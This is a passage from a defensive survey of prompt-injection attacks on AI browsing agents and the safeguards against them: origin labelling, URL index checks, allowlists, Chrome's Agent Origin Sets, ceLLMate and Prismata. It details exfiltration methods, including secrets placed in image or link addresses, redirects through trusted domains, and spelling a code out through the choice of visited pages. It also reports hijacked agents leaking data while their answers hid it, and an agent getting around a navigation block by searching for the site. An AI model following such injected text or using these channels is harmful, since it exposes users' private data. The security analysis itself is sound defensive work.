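If the text the agent is about to type matches something in the database, SOPGuard can use the stored label. Otherwise, it has to prompt the model to identify where the text came from. SOPBench counts only exact copies as violations, and these should be the easiest leaks to label. It wouldn't count a paraphrased leak that SOPGuard missed, so the 0.00 result is little evidence of how well SOPGuard handles paraphrase.

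Wang and colleagues tested derived text separately. They had the agent read pages from two to ten origins and then produce a series of results, each of which could build on earlier ones. Human annotators recorded which origins each result came from. To score the model's labels, the researchers divided the number of origins that both the model and the annotators named by the number that either named. If a result came from a bank and an airline and the model named only the bank, the score was 0.5. GPT-5.4 and o3 averaged at least 0.955 at every number of origins, while GPT-5.4-mini did worse but stayed above 0.9 with up to eight origins. An average of 0.955 could mean that the model missed one of two origins in about one of every eleven results.

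Many such mistakes would be harmless. If text from a bank and an airline loses the airline label, SOPGuard will still stop the agent from typing it into Reddit, because the remaining bank label doesn't match Reddit. Mistakes are dangerous when they leave only the destination's label or no label, since SOPGuard lets unlabelled text through.

An attacker can try to cause these mistakes, because the model that assigns the labels also reads the attacker's page. A further test on 100 cases used planted text designed to convince the model that what it was about to write came only from the current page. Handwritten versions barely raised the violation rate, while automatically refined ones raised it slightly and took many more attempts to develop. These results are encouraging, but Wang and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may exist.

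### Leaks and actions that SOPGuard doesn't check

Zverev and colleagues tested SOPGuard with a much harsher method. They built 28 linked websites and 56 attacks, and assumed that the attacker controls the model's output whenever attacker-written text reaches it. For most attacks, the test software replaced the model's chosen action with the attacker's. The results therefore measure what a defence blocks once the model has failed, not how often models fail. Even though the researchers also assumed a user who always recognises an unsafe request, between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model.

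This is partly because SOPGuard doesn't claim to stop unauthorised actions, which were the goal of half of the 56 attacks. But with Claude Sonnet 5, 41 attacks succeeded on average, so at least 13 of the 28 attempted leaks must have succeeded too. In one of them, a direct message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email into their public profile. Both pages had the same origin, so SOPGuard gave no warning, and the leak succeeded in all 25 runs.

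The researchers designed the test to compare SOPGuard with their own system, SPIDES. In SPIDES, a site's operator marks which parts of a page are trustworthy and who may read them, and the browser replaces untrusted and confidential text with placeholders before the model sees the page. The model can ask to see the hidden text, but that text's restrictions then apply to everything the model does afterwards. For example, if it has read a stranger's comment, it needs the user's approval before it can click anything or open a page on a site where the user might have an account. This requirement would interrupt an attacker's attempt to send the agent to the user's mailbox or bank, whether or not the attacker had fooled the model.

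No attack succeeded against SPIDES. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol completed 86% of harmless tasks with SPIDES and about 91% without a defence. SPIDES doesn't rely on a model to identify where its text came from, so paraphrasing can't remove a label. However, it requested approval 1.84 times per completed task, about eight times as often as SOPGuard. It also depends on site operators labelling their pages correctly. The researchers labelled all the test sites themselves, and labelling millions of real sites would be much harder. They argue that the work is similar to adding the accessibility information that many sites already provide.

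### Giving the agent less access

A hijacked agent can't read a mailbox it isn't signed in to. Atlas warned users that attackers might break through its safeguards and impersonate them on logged-in sites, according to Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025). It offered a logged-out mode in which the agent didn't use existing cookies, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. OpenAI's launch text, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, adds that the agent wouldn't be logged in to any account without the user's specific approval.

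In logged-out mode, the WhatsApp attack on Atlas would have reached a login page instead of the user's contacts. But this mode doesn't protect accounts that the user signs in to for the task, or details in the user's request, such as the dishwasher owner's login.

With this protection on, the agent can't check an order, answer an email or add an event to a calendar unless the user signs it in. These tasks are some of the main reasons to have a browsing agent, so many users will probably turn the protection off. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas's logged-in mode was a persistent setting, so a user who switched to it for one task could leave their accounts exposed during the next.

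OpenAI has discontinued ChatGPT Atlas, and the replacements seem to offer more access. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser* reports that the new ChatGPT desktop app can log in to accounts, and that OpenAI is adding a cloud browser for agents on its own servers. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026) adds that the app's browser supports password managers and autofill. The agent in Atlas couldn't use saved passwords or autofill data, and BGR doesn't say whether the agent in the new app can or only the user can.

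A user can also run the agent in a separate browser profile with its own cookies, history and saved logins. Trail of Bits recommends that developers build in this kind of separation, using either a second browser instance or a stripped-down browser in a sandbox. The separation would keep the user's existing accounts out of the chat and stop the agent from changing the user's own sessions. An injection could still enter the chat, and the agent could still send out anything it had learned during the task, including in the URLs it opens. Chrome instead keeps the agent in the user's browser and tries to limit which origins the agent can use for a task.

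| Arrangement | Accounts a hijacked agent can use | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday browser | All that are signed in | No extra work |
| Logged-out mode | Any the user signs in to for the task | No help with accounts until the user signs in |
| Separate profile with a few accounts | Those accounts, on every task | Setting up the profile and keeping it separate |
| New profile for each task | Those the user signs in to for that task | Signing in every time, often with a verification code |

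A separate profile protects less if it contains the user's main email account, because a hijacked agent may use the mailbox, as in the Comet chain, to get into accounts the user never added to the profile. A user who leaves email out avoids this, but has to enter verification codes by hand and can't ask the agent to handle messages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner go further and recommend avoiding agentic browsers for now.

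## How opening a link can leak data

A hijacked agent can leak private data by opening a link. To load the page, it sends the page's address to a server, and that address can contain the data. Even an agent that can only read web pages, and can't fill in forms or post replies, can therefore leak data.

### What a request sends

In the address `https://shop.example/search?q=red+shoes`, the part after the question mark passes the search words to the shop's server. An attacker can plant text that gets the agent to open an address on the attacker's own server, with the user's email address in place of the search words. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. The attacker can then read the email address in the server's log, even if the page itself is blank.

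Browsers fetch most pages with GET, a type of request for retrieving material. An agent limited to GET requests is not read-only, because the address in each request still carries information out, as אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם points out in the blog post *The Read-Only Lie*. Zenity's calendar attack on Comet extracted the user's files this way.

*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) demonstrates the leak with an assistant that has access to a company's knowledge base and a web search tool. The user asks for a summary of a blog post, which contains hidden instructions. Following them, the assistant looks up confidential information, puts it in a web address and opens that address with the same tool it used to read the post.

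*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such an attack works on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. The user always asked the agent to summarize a page, and the attacker's text was in the page's title, description, body or link text. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), and in none of 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer gave no sign of the leak.

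The test favoured the attacker because the model was small, its instructions were minimal, and the secret was in plain view in its context. The 88% figure is therefore a poor guide to commercial agents. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), a model that leaked in up to 100% of trials through OpenAI's developer interface leaked in none of 48 trials in ChatGPT. With only 48 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, and the paper doesn't attribute the result to any particular safeguard. The 95% figure is more useful because it suggests that checking only an agent's answers would miss most leaks.

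A filter could look for secrets in each address before the agent opens it, but the agent can disguise them. Lan and colleagues had the agent split a secret into four pieces and send each in its own request. They report that sensitive data appeared in the first request in 26% of these runs, compared with 97% when the agent sent everything at once. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper reports only 16% for the first three requests together, which by its own definition can't be lower than the figure for the first request alone. The idea is still sound, since four characters look harmless on their own. Splitting made the attack less reliable, with the agent contacting the attacker's server in 77% of split runs and 99% of the others.

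### Images, previews and redirects

If a chatbot's reply includes the address of an image, the app requests the image to display it. An injection that gets the model to write private data into that address can leak the data without a click. Johann Rehberger reported this flaw to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. According to his post on the security blog Embrace The Red, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft fixed Bing Chat that May with a content security policy, which limits where a page may load images from. OpenAI added its first check, `url_safe`, that December.

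A list of permitted image servers can become outdated. Willison describes an attack on Salesforce's assistant in which text planted in a sales lead made the assistant put customers' email addresses into an image URL. Salesforce still permitted images from a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered the domain and received the data.

Link previews can leak data in much the same way. Slack and Discord fetch any link posted in a chat to show its title and a picture. Willison (2024) identified this as a way for a hijacked chatbot to leak data. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw, a popular agent that people can use through messaging apps, was vulnerable on Telegram with its default settings. Users can turn previews off in OpenClaw's configuration, and apps that post to Slack can turn them off for their own messages. Because the messaging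 service makes the request, a check on the agent's own browsing wouldn't catch this leak.

Loading an image or a preview doesn't take the agent to another page, so it isn't a hop, and a defence that checks only hops will miss it.

Redirects can bypass any check that trusts whole sites. Tenable (2025) found that `url_safe` always accepted addresses at bing.com. Bing's search results use tracking links that start at bing.com and forward the visitor to the actual site, so `url_safe` would accept a tracking link to an attacker's site if Bing had indexed it. These links were fixed, so the attacker couldn't add private data to them. Instead, according to ThreatCluster's *Researchers trick ChatGPT into prompt injecting itself*, the researchers made a page for every letter, got Bing to index them all and collected the tracking links, which gave them an accepted address for each letter of the alphabet.

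Lan and colleagues recommend checking where redirects lead, but their experiment offers little support for this because it involved no redirects. The defence they call redirect detection stopped every leak in the test. It rejected addresses with suspicious endings or with words such as "collect" in the path, and the attacker's address in the paper's example contains that word.

### OpenAI's check on addresses

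In January 2026, OpenAI described a safeguard that checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation:

1. A crawler, a program that explores public web pages, builds an index of the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the index.
3. If it finds a match, the agent loads the page or image.
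4. If it finds none, the software either tells the agent to try a different site or shows the user a warning with the address. The user decides whether to open it.

Suppose `https://news.example/story` is in the index. The agent can open it, but if planted text gets the agent to add `?user=alice`, the new address is not in the index, even though it is on the same site. An address that was public before the conversation began is unlikely to contain something the agent learned during it. Rehberger adds that, as he understands it, ChatGPT also accepts any address the user types, for the rest of that chat. Chrome makes a similar check on addresses that its model writes.

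OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a check on the starting site can miss the real destination. People also visit far more sites than any such list would contain, and frequent warnings teach them to click through without thinking.

Exact matching deals with the redirect problem well. To send a secret through a trusted site's redirect, the agent has to include the secret in the address it requests, and that address won't be in the index. Frequent warnings are harder to avoid, because a browsing agent may need to open shopping baskets, site searches and password resets, which often have addresses that no public crawler would have seen. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the warning appears or how often users open the link anyway.

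OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) calls the safeguard Safe Url and says it detects when the assistant would send information from the conversation to a third party. The index doesn't measure this directly, because an unfamiliar address may contain nothing private and, as the next part explains, a familiar one can still convey a secret. OpenAI applied Safe Url to navigations and bookmarks in Atlas and to searches and navigations in Deep Research, ChatGPT's research agent.

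OpenAI claims only that the check stops an agent from quietly leaking user-specific data through the address itself. The page may still contain false or manipulative content or hostile instructions, and the agent may still type private data into a form there.

The check also has to run everywhere that software loads an address. Rehberger worries that some OpenAI developers might not know about it, and recalls that the company's macOS and iOS apps once lacked the earlier version. PromptArmor found a similar gap in the viewer that developers use to read their OpenAI logs. A customer's app had blocked a reply containing a malicious image, but when someone opened the log of that conversation, the viewer loaded the image and leaked the data.

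### Information in the choice of pages

An agent can leak a secret through which pages it opens and in what order, without putting any of the secret in an address. Suppose an attacker has ten public pages, one for each digit. To send the code 407, the agent opens the pages for 4, 0 and 7 in that order, and the attacker reads the code from the server's log. All ten addresses could be in OpenAI's index, because none contains private data.

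Rehberger described this trick in 2023 and says it still applies. *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, the paper that accompanies OpenAI's January post, also discusses it. Rehberger points out that a larger website or blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit, and that an attacker could use thousands.

A choice among $k$ pages carries $\log_2 k$ bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the agent makes $v$ visits and can return to the same page, the number of possible sequences is

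$$k^v, \quad \text{or } v\log_2 k \text{ bits}$$

With 32 pages, each visit carries 5 bits. Four visits carry 20 bits and allow $32^4$ = 1,048,576 sequences, enough to give each of the million six-digit codes its own sequence. An attacker could use this method to steal a secret like the one-time password in the Comet chain.

These figures are an upper limit because the agent has to translate the code into the right pages and make every visit correctly. If it gets each visit right 95% of the time, it gets all four right about 81% of the time. An attacker may prefer to use ten pages and six visits. At the same reliability, the agent gets all six right about 74% of the time, but it only has to look up one digit at a time.

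Radware, another security company, demonstrated a working version before OpenAI published its safeguard. Its earlier attack, *ShadowLeak*, used an email to make Deep Research leak data from the user's inbox. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's machine or company network couldn't detect it. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from modifying web addresses. Radware's *ZombieAgent* got around this with an email that supplied a ready-made address for every letter and digit. ChatGPT spelled out the secret by opening these addresses exactly as written.

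Radware reported the attack in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it. This stops attackers from using newly invented addresses, but they can still prepare public pages in advance.

### Whether barring repeat visits helps

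To reduce the remaining leak, Rehberger suggests that the software could refuse to open the same full address twice in a session, or could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and reuse it. Either way, the attacker's server would see only the first visit to each page. He hadn't recently tested whether OpenAI already does this.

Without repeats, the number of possible sequences falls to

$$k(k-1)(k-2)\cdots(k-v+1)$$

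Four visits among 32 pages allow 32 × 31 × 30 × 29 = 863,040 sequences, slightly too few for all one million six-digit codes. A fifth visit raises the total to 24,165,120. The attacker could instead add two pages and keep to four visits, which gives 1,113,024. The rule is therefore only a small obstacle to an attacker with 32 pages.

The rule helps more if the attacker has fewer pages. The table shows how many visits it takes to send any six-digit code:

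| Attacker's pages | Visits with repeats | Visits without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | Impossible |
| 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 32 | 4 | 5 |
| 100 | 3 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 2 |

With nine pages or fewer, an agent that can't revisit pages has fewer than a million possible sequences of visits. Long secrets are also harder to send. A random key of 32 lowercase letters and digits contains about 165 bits, which would take 34 visits among 32 pages if the agent can revisit them. If it can't, the visits can carry at most about 119 bits, so the whole key can't get out in one session.

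A cap on visits makes the rule against revisiting pages more effective. If the attacker has ten pages and the software allows six visits, an agent that can revisit pages can send any six-digit code. Without repeat visits, there are only 151,200 six-page sequences, so each would have to stand for six or seven codes. The attacker might still get in if the login page accepts several guesses. If the attacker has 32 pages and the cap is four visits, 86% of codes can have their own sequence without repeat visits.

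The rule does little against ZombieAgent's method, because Radware also labelled each address with a position. One address means "4 in first place" and another means "4 in second place". A six-digit code then takes 60 addresses and six visits, with no repeats. The requests can also arrive in any order, which removes another difficulty Rehberger had noted for attackers. A 32-character key would take 1,152 addresses. Under OpenAI's check, all of these would have to be in the index, but they could be ordinary pages on one large site.

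The attacker can recover a six-digit code even if the requests arrive out of order and have no position labels. There are 3,365,856 ways to choose seven pages out of 32, which is more than the one million possible codes, so each code can have its own set of seven pages.

Barring repeat visits to a page would also disrupt ordinary work, such as returning to search results or checking whether an order has gone through. Reusing a saved copy of the page is less disruptive, but the agent may then act on outdated information.

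### Opening only addresses the agent has seen

A simpler rule, which needs no public index, is to let the model open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web fetch tool* describes a tool that works this way. The address can come from the user's message, a tool the developer runs, or an earlier search result or fetched page, but the model can't open an address it composed itself. The documentation still warns of residual risk and advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. Developers can cap the number of fetches, but there is no default limit.

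This rule stops an agent from adding a user's name to an attacker's address. But a page the agent fetches becomes part of the conversation, so the attacker can supply addresses by writing links on it. When Anthropic released the tool, Willison (2025) hoped for a stricter rule that would accept only addresses from the user's prompts.

In July 2026, the researcher Ayush Paul showed how an attacker could exploit the difference. He built a website for a fake coffee shop that told Claude to find the user's profile by browsing an alphabetical directory (Willison, 2026). Claude followed the link for the first letter of the user's name, and the next page offered links for the second letter. Claude continued link by link, spelling out the user's name, home city and employer, which it knew from its memory of past conversations.

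Each choice among 26 letters carries about 4.7 bits, close to what a choice among 32 fixed pages carries. But Paul's server could generate new links after every choice. Each address was one letter longer than the last, so the agent never had to visit the same one twice, and blocking repeat visits would not have helped. A low cap on fetches would have stopped the agent before it spelled out the full name.

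Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally and didn't pay Paul a bounty. According to Willison, Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links on pages it has fetched. An attacker could in principle still leak data through the tool's choice of which search result to open, but would have to get a whole set of pages into the results.

The rules differ mainly in how much preparation they require of the attacker:

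| What the agent may open | What an attacker can still use |
|---|---|
| Any address on a trusted site | Redirects from that site |
| Any address it has seen, including in attacker text | An alphabet of links, or new links generated after each choice |
| Addresses in a public index | A choice among pages indexed in advance |
| Addresses from the user or from search results | A choice among the attacker's pages in those results |
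| Addresses the user typed | Very little, unless the user typed several of the attacker's addresses |

OpenAI's index would probably have stopped Paul's attack, because the address containing each partial spelling would already have to be public. There are about 141 trillion ten-letter strings, far more than anyone could get indexed. But an attacker with one public page for each letter could still get the same name by having the agent visit the pages in order.

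The two strictest rules suit a tool that fetches documents better than they suit a browsing agent. Many of the links an agent needs to click are on pages it has just opened, such as the link from a product page to the warranty terms. Forbidding those clicks would stop Paul's attack and most navigation chains, but it would also prevent much of the browsing people want the agent to do.

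## Restricting the sites an agent may visit

A browser can let an agent click links freely within a restricted set of sites. In the Reddit attack on Comet, the user only wanted a summary of one Reddit page, so confining the agent to Reddit would have stopped the chain at its first hop.

### Five kinds of restriction

- A **blocklist** names sites the agent may not open. Every other site is open.
- A **fixed allowlist** names the only sites the agent may open, whatever the task. An employer's administrator usually writes it.
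- A **task allowlist** does the same for a single task. A person or a program draws it up from the user's request.
- A **hop limit** caps the number of hops in a task, wherever they lead.
- **Separate permission to read and to act** lets the agent see some sites without clicking or typing on them.

With any of these, the browser can ask the user instead of refusing outright.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to compare prices for an office coffee grinder at two large shops, A and B, and anywhere else that looks good, then put the cheapest one in the basket. The agent starts from a blank tab and opens A, then B, then C, a small specialist shop it already knows about. On C, a review planted by an attacker links to site D for a discount code, and the agent follows the link. Text on D instructs it to fetch the code from the user's webmail. The attacker chose the last two of these five hops,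 to D and to the webmail.

| Restriction | Shop A | Shop B | Shop C | Site D | Webmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of known scams and banks | Open | Open | Open | Open, unless already listed | Open |
| Fixed allowlist of A and the webmail | Open | Refused | Refused | Refused | Open |
| Task allowlist of A and B | Open | Open | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Limit of three hops | Open | Open | Open | Refused | Refused |
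| Read anywhere, act only on A and B | Full access | Full access | Read only | Read only | Read only |

The task allowlist stops both of the attacker's hops, but the user never learns C's price. The fixed allowlist has to include the webmail because employees need it for other tasks, so a planted review on A could still send the agent directly to the webmail.

The hop limit works here only because the planted review was on the third shop. On shop A, the same review could have led the agent to D and the webmail on its second and third hops. Most of the chains demonstrated against commercial browsers need two to four attacker-chosen hops, so a limit low enough to stop them would also prevent the agent from comparing more than a few shops.

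Read-only access lets the agent report C's price without putting anything in C's basket. But it also lets a hijacked agent read the webmail, which the agent could then leak by including the text in the address of the next page it opens. So limiting where an agent may act is not enough if it can read everything.

Blocklists are better at protecting valuable sites than at keeping out hostile ones, because an attacker can register a new domain that no list includes, while a bank rarely changes its address. Some web agents refuse to open local network addresses and the browser's own settings pages, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). Chrome's agent needs the user's confirmation before opening any site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals.

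Chrome also offers administrators a fixed allowlist and blocklist for its agent, auto browse. Google's support page *Gemini in Chrome* lists policies that allow or block the agent by web address. According to that page, auto browse isn't available to managed users, but Google has announced that eligible Workspace users in the US now have it.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google launched auto browse in January 2026. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reports Google's example of a family trip, for which Gemini opens several airline and hotel sites to compare prices. A user who asks for this may not know which sites the agent will need, so Agent Origin Sets, the design Parker described in December 2025, builds the list of permitted sites during the task.

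For each task, the browser keeps two sets of origins. The agent may read content from origins in the read-only set, and may also click and type on those in the read-writable set. If a page contains a frame from an origin in neither set, the browser doesn't send that frame to the model, so an injection in an unrelated advertisement would never reach it. The agent can share data from either set only with read-writable origins. In the grinder example, A and B could be read-writable and C read-only, while the webmail would be in neither set.

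The planning model can propose a new origin but can't add one. A separate gating function decides whether the origin is relevant to the task. This function receives no untrusted web content, so text on a page can't instruct it directly. The planning model may use pages that the user has shared with it, but the gating function must still approve any new origin. Chrome classifies other tools as read or write and checks calls to them in a similar way.

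The checks on a hop depend on what started it:

- If the planner wants to open an origin outside the readable set, a variant of the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that reviews the agent's actions, judges whether the origin is relevant. Chrome adds the origin and starts loading the page only if the critic approves.
- If the planner wrote the address itself, a fixed rule also requires it to be a known, public address, because an invented one could carry private data.
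- If a page moves the browser to a new origin on its own, the same critic checks the destination.

The browser can refuse any origin outside the sets without relying on a model. But a model still decides which origins belong in the sets, and the gate has little information. In the dishwasher example, it would receive a request for a warranty repair and an address the attacker had chosen to look like a repair service's, so it might well approve. It should do much better against the Reddit attack on Comet, where none of the hops suited the task.

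### What Chrome has shipped

Parker says that the first version tracked only the read-writable set, because Google couldn't tell how much friction the full design would cause until it saw real tasks. That version could limit where the agent acted, but it had no separate limit on what the model could read. Tests by Roesner and Kohlbrenner a few weeks later are consistent with this: Chrome with Gemini read content that a page had embedded from another site. The tests don't prove that the readable set was missing, because a gate could also have allowed the embedded content as relevant.

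The source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Chrome is built, shows how the gate works. For each task, the browser keeps a list of origins that the agent may open without asking the user. The list applies to every navigation, including those that a page starts itself. Chromium checks a navigation when the request begins and again at each redirect. If the destination is on the blocklist, the browser can prompt the user to confirm it. If the destination is new, the browser can query Google's server about whether it is relevant to the task.

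In an undated copy of Chromium's settings, navigation gating, the blocklist and confirmation for sensitive sites are on by default. The relevance check for new origins and a "dark launch" mode are off. According to comments in Chromium, the browser in "dark launch" mode requests the server's decision but only logs it. Another default lets the agent's own requests implicitly add new origins to the list of allowed origins. This could be safe if a server had already approved the request, but the settings don't show whether that happens.

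Google can change these defaults remotely through field trials, so they aren't reliable evidence of what users have. They do show that a check can be in the browser's code without being active.

Google's later statements don't settle the question. In April, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) said that the team was tuning the defences based on real use and had built more attack datasets to test them. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) said that Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to the task and stops a compromised agent from acting freely on unrelated sites where the user is logged in, but it didn't mention a separate readable set. Two weeks later, *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* (Dsilva, 2026) announced auto browse for paying subscribers on Android in the US, so the question now applies to phones too.

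Chrome did better than the other four products in the tests that Zenity presented at Black Hat in August 2026. According to the trade outlet SC Media, the researchers couldn't get Gemini to tamper with local files and had trouble getting it to open a malicious address, though they eventually did. Google was the only one of the five companies to fix every flaw Zenity reported. But the researchers did get Gemini to delete servers on Amazon Web Services, and a hostile site could fill the browsing history of any of the five products with pages the user hadn't chosen to visit.

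The results are encouraging for Chrome, but they don't isolate the effect of Agent Origin Sets. Google also trains Gemini against known attacks, scans pages for injections and reviews proposed actions, and any of these may have stopped an attack.

### Hostile text on approved sites

The argument for an allowlist assumes that hostile pages are outside the list, that someone can write the list before the task begins, and that an attacker can't get the agent to visit a site that isn't on it. If all three assumptions hold, injected text never reaches the agent.

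The weakest claim is that hostile pages lie outside the list of approved domains. Companies often confine agents to such a list, but Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) point out in *IPI-proxy* that this doesn't keep out text from attackers. An attacker who can edit a wiki page, post a comment or control a third-party widget on an approved domain can plant an injection there.

Existing benchmarks are poor at testing agents confined to a list of approved sites, because they put hostile text on special test sites that such agents can't open. Adding those sites to the list would change the policy under test. IPI-proxy instead sits between the agent and the web. When the agent requests a page from an approved site, the tool inserts an injection into the real page before it reaches the agent. Chen and colleagues assembled 820 attack texts from six published collections for this purpose.

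The paper describes the tool but gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often a confined agent would follow an injection. The tool records a successful leak when the agent contacts a tracking server. If the allowlist covers every request and leaves out that server, the browser will block the contact even when the agent has followed the injection. A tester who sees no leak might then wrongly conclude that the model resisted.

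An allowlist can therefore limit the damage even when it lets hostile text in, as a list containing only Reddit would have done in the attack on Comet. But it does nothing against attacks that stay on one approved site, such as the GitLab attacks in WASP or the Instagram attack that Trail of Bits demonstrated.

Some approved sites also let strangers publish whole pages. Anyone can create a Google Form, and its address is on Google's own domain. An administrator who approves that domain for office documents may also approve an attacker's form. In SOPBench, agents leaked data to Google Forms more often than to any other kind of page.

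Lists also go out of date. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* warns about domains that expire after someone has approved them, as happened with the image server in the attack on Salesforce's assistant. It recommends replacing manual lists with automated ratings of a domain's reputation, which would also be less work for users. But Reddit and GitHub have good reputations, so these ratings wouldn't help against a comment planted there.

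### Writing the list before the task

*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could draw up a task list from the user's request alone. The model sees no web pages at this stage, so an attacker's text can't influence the list. For "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon", it should return Amazon's domain. For "purchase a coffee maker", it should return nothing, because the request doesn't specify a site. In that case, ceLLMate refuses access.

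When the request named no site, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 correctly returned an empty list in 96% to 99% of cases. When it named one to three sites, they found the right ones at least 99% of the time, except that GPT-5.1 scored 93% on requests with one site. The most common mistake on requests that named no site was to guess from a keyword, such as choosing Sony's website because the user had mentioned a Sony television.

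These scores measure how well a model recognises the sites a user has named, not how often users can name every site a task needs. If a user asks to compare prices "anywhere that looks good", the test counts an empty list as correct, but the user gets no prices.

A model could propose likely shops for the user to approve, which would make some open-ended tasks possible again. But it couldn't anticipate a site that depends on what the agent finds, such as the customs broker's site in the parcel example, which the user learns about only from the courier's page. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) makes the same objection to CaMeL, a defence that plans every action before the agent reads untrusted content and so struggles with web tasks whose next step depends on data found along the way.

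Chrome avoids this problem by adding origins during the task. The planner may already have read hostile text before an origin is added, so the security of the list depends on the gate. If the gate approves site D because a discount code seems relevant to buying a grinder, the browser has allowed the agent to go beyond the shops the user chose.

### Keeping the agent on the list

An agent whose "navigate" command is restricted to a list of permitted sites can still leave the list by clicking links. Meng and colleagues examined an attack on OpenAI's Operator in which the attacker used a planted GitHub issue to instruct the agent to read the user's private email address on Hacker News and send it to the attacker. They then tried blocking direct navigation to Hacker News in a different agent, Browser Use. Without any instruction from an attacker to do so, the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo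 and clicked the result, as a person would to get around a broken link.

The browser therefore has to check the destination of every navigation, whatever started it, and of every redirect. Checking each redirect would have stopped the BioShocking attack from reaching GitHub, unless GitHub was on the list because the user's task needed it.

ceLLMate goes further and checks web requests. Clicks and keystrokes have no fixed meaning, because the same click can open an email or delete it, but the request that the browser then sends usually shows which. On GitLab, for example, a certain request always means "add an SSH key". ceLLMate uses this in three stages:

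1. A site's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which lists the requests that matter for security and what each one does. They or another trusted party also write policies, such as "allow viewing the shopping basket" or "allow purchases up to a set amount".
2. When the user gives the agent a task, a model picks the sites and then the smallest set of policies that would allow the task. The user confirms them.
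3. A browser extension checks each request against those policies and refuses requests to unrelated sites. Nothing the agent reads can change the policies.

This can make a permission much narrower than access to a site. For instance, a permission could let the agent place one order under $50, and a counter would stop it from placing a second. An ordinary allowlist that included the shop would permit both orders.

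To test the third stage, the researchers assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent. They wrote 12 scripts, one for each of WASP's attacker goals on GitLab, and ran them under policies chosen for a harmless task, such as commenting on an issue. ceLLMate blocked all 12. Pages took 7% to 15% longer to load, which users would hardly notice because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model.

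All 12 goals required actions that the task didn't need, such as deleting a project. Meng and colleagues say that ceLLMate can't stop an agent from misusing a permitted action. An agent allowed to comment on issues could post a secret in a public comment, much as Comet posted the password on Reddit. The team left out WASP's forum attacks partly because most of them are ordinary comments with harmful content.

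ceLLMate also depends on sites doing the preparation. The researchers wrote the GitLab sitemap by hand, with 51 entries. If a sitemap is missing an action, ceLLMate gives no more protection for that action than the browser already did. It also doesn't check WebSockets, a type of continuous connection that many sites use for live updates.

Permission to visit a site also has to cover the other servers the site relies on. The researchers' sample policy for Amazon allows the servers that supply its pictures, along with Amazon's advertising servers. The shop may need these servers to work properly, but outsiders can pay to put text in advertisements. Allowing a single shop can therefore expose the agent to text from people unconnected with the shop.

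### Leaving the choice to the user

Claude in Chrome leaves more of these decisions to its user. The unsigned online guide *Prompt Injection* says that the extension asks for consent before consequential actions, including navigations, and that an organisation's administrator can switch it off. The guide recommends setting a list of sites at the start of each session and asking again before the agent leaves them. It advises asking once per domain, because users who have to approve every address will soon stop reading the prompts.

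The guide isn't an official Anthropic document, so it is weak evidence of how the extension behaves today. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn users about Claude in Chrome in particular, because as a browser extension it can insert code into web pages. That code runs inside a site the agent is already allowed to use, so a permission that only controls which sites the agent visits wouldn't restrict it. Zenity's attack on the extension ran code in this way and worked even when the agent was set to ask before acting.

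### Restrictions within a page

If hostile text can appear on approved sites, a browser can also restrict the agent's access to parts of a page. Prismata sets separate permissions for reading and acting on those parts. For example, it might let an agent buying a bow tie read reviews but not reply to them, and it would disable the account settings button.

Labelling the parts is difficult because a model has to read the page to decide which parts are safe, and the page may contain an attack on that model. Prismata therefore gives the model only a small part at a time. To judge a button, the model receives the user's task, the button's own text and the layers of page code that contain it, but not a hostile review elsewhere on the page. Villa and Tan sampled over 90,000 pieces of untrusted content on more than 1,500 popular sites and found that only 1.2% lay in the layers around something the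 agent could click or fill in.

A second check works from the outermost layer inwards. If a layer is headed "Customer reviews", the check treats everything inside it as users' text before the model reads any of it. With both checks in place, an attacker's text could still influence the decision about an element in about 0.1% of the sampled cases.

Prismata reduced the average success rate of the main attacks from 85.5% to 0.7%. Under attack, the agent completed 23.0% of users' tasks with Prismata and 4.5% without it. Villa and Tan designed it for harmless sites that contain hostile text, so it doesn't replace a restriction on sites. It also doesn't stop a fake review from persuading the agent to buy the wrong bow tie, because the task requires reading reviews.

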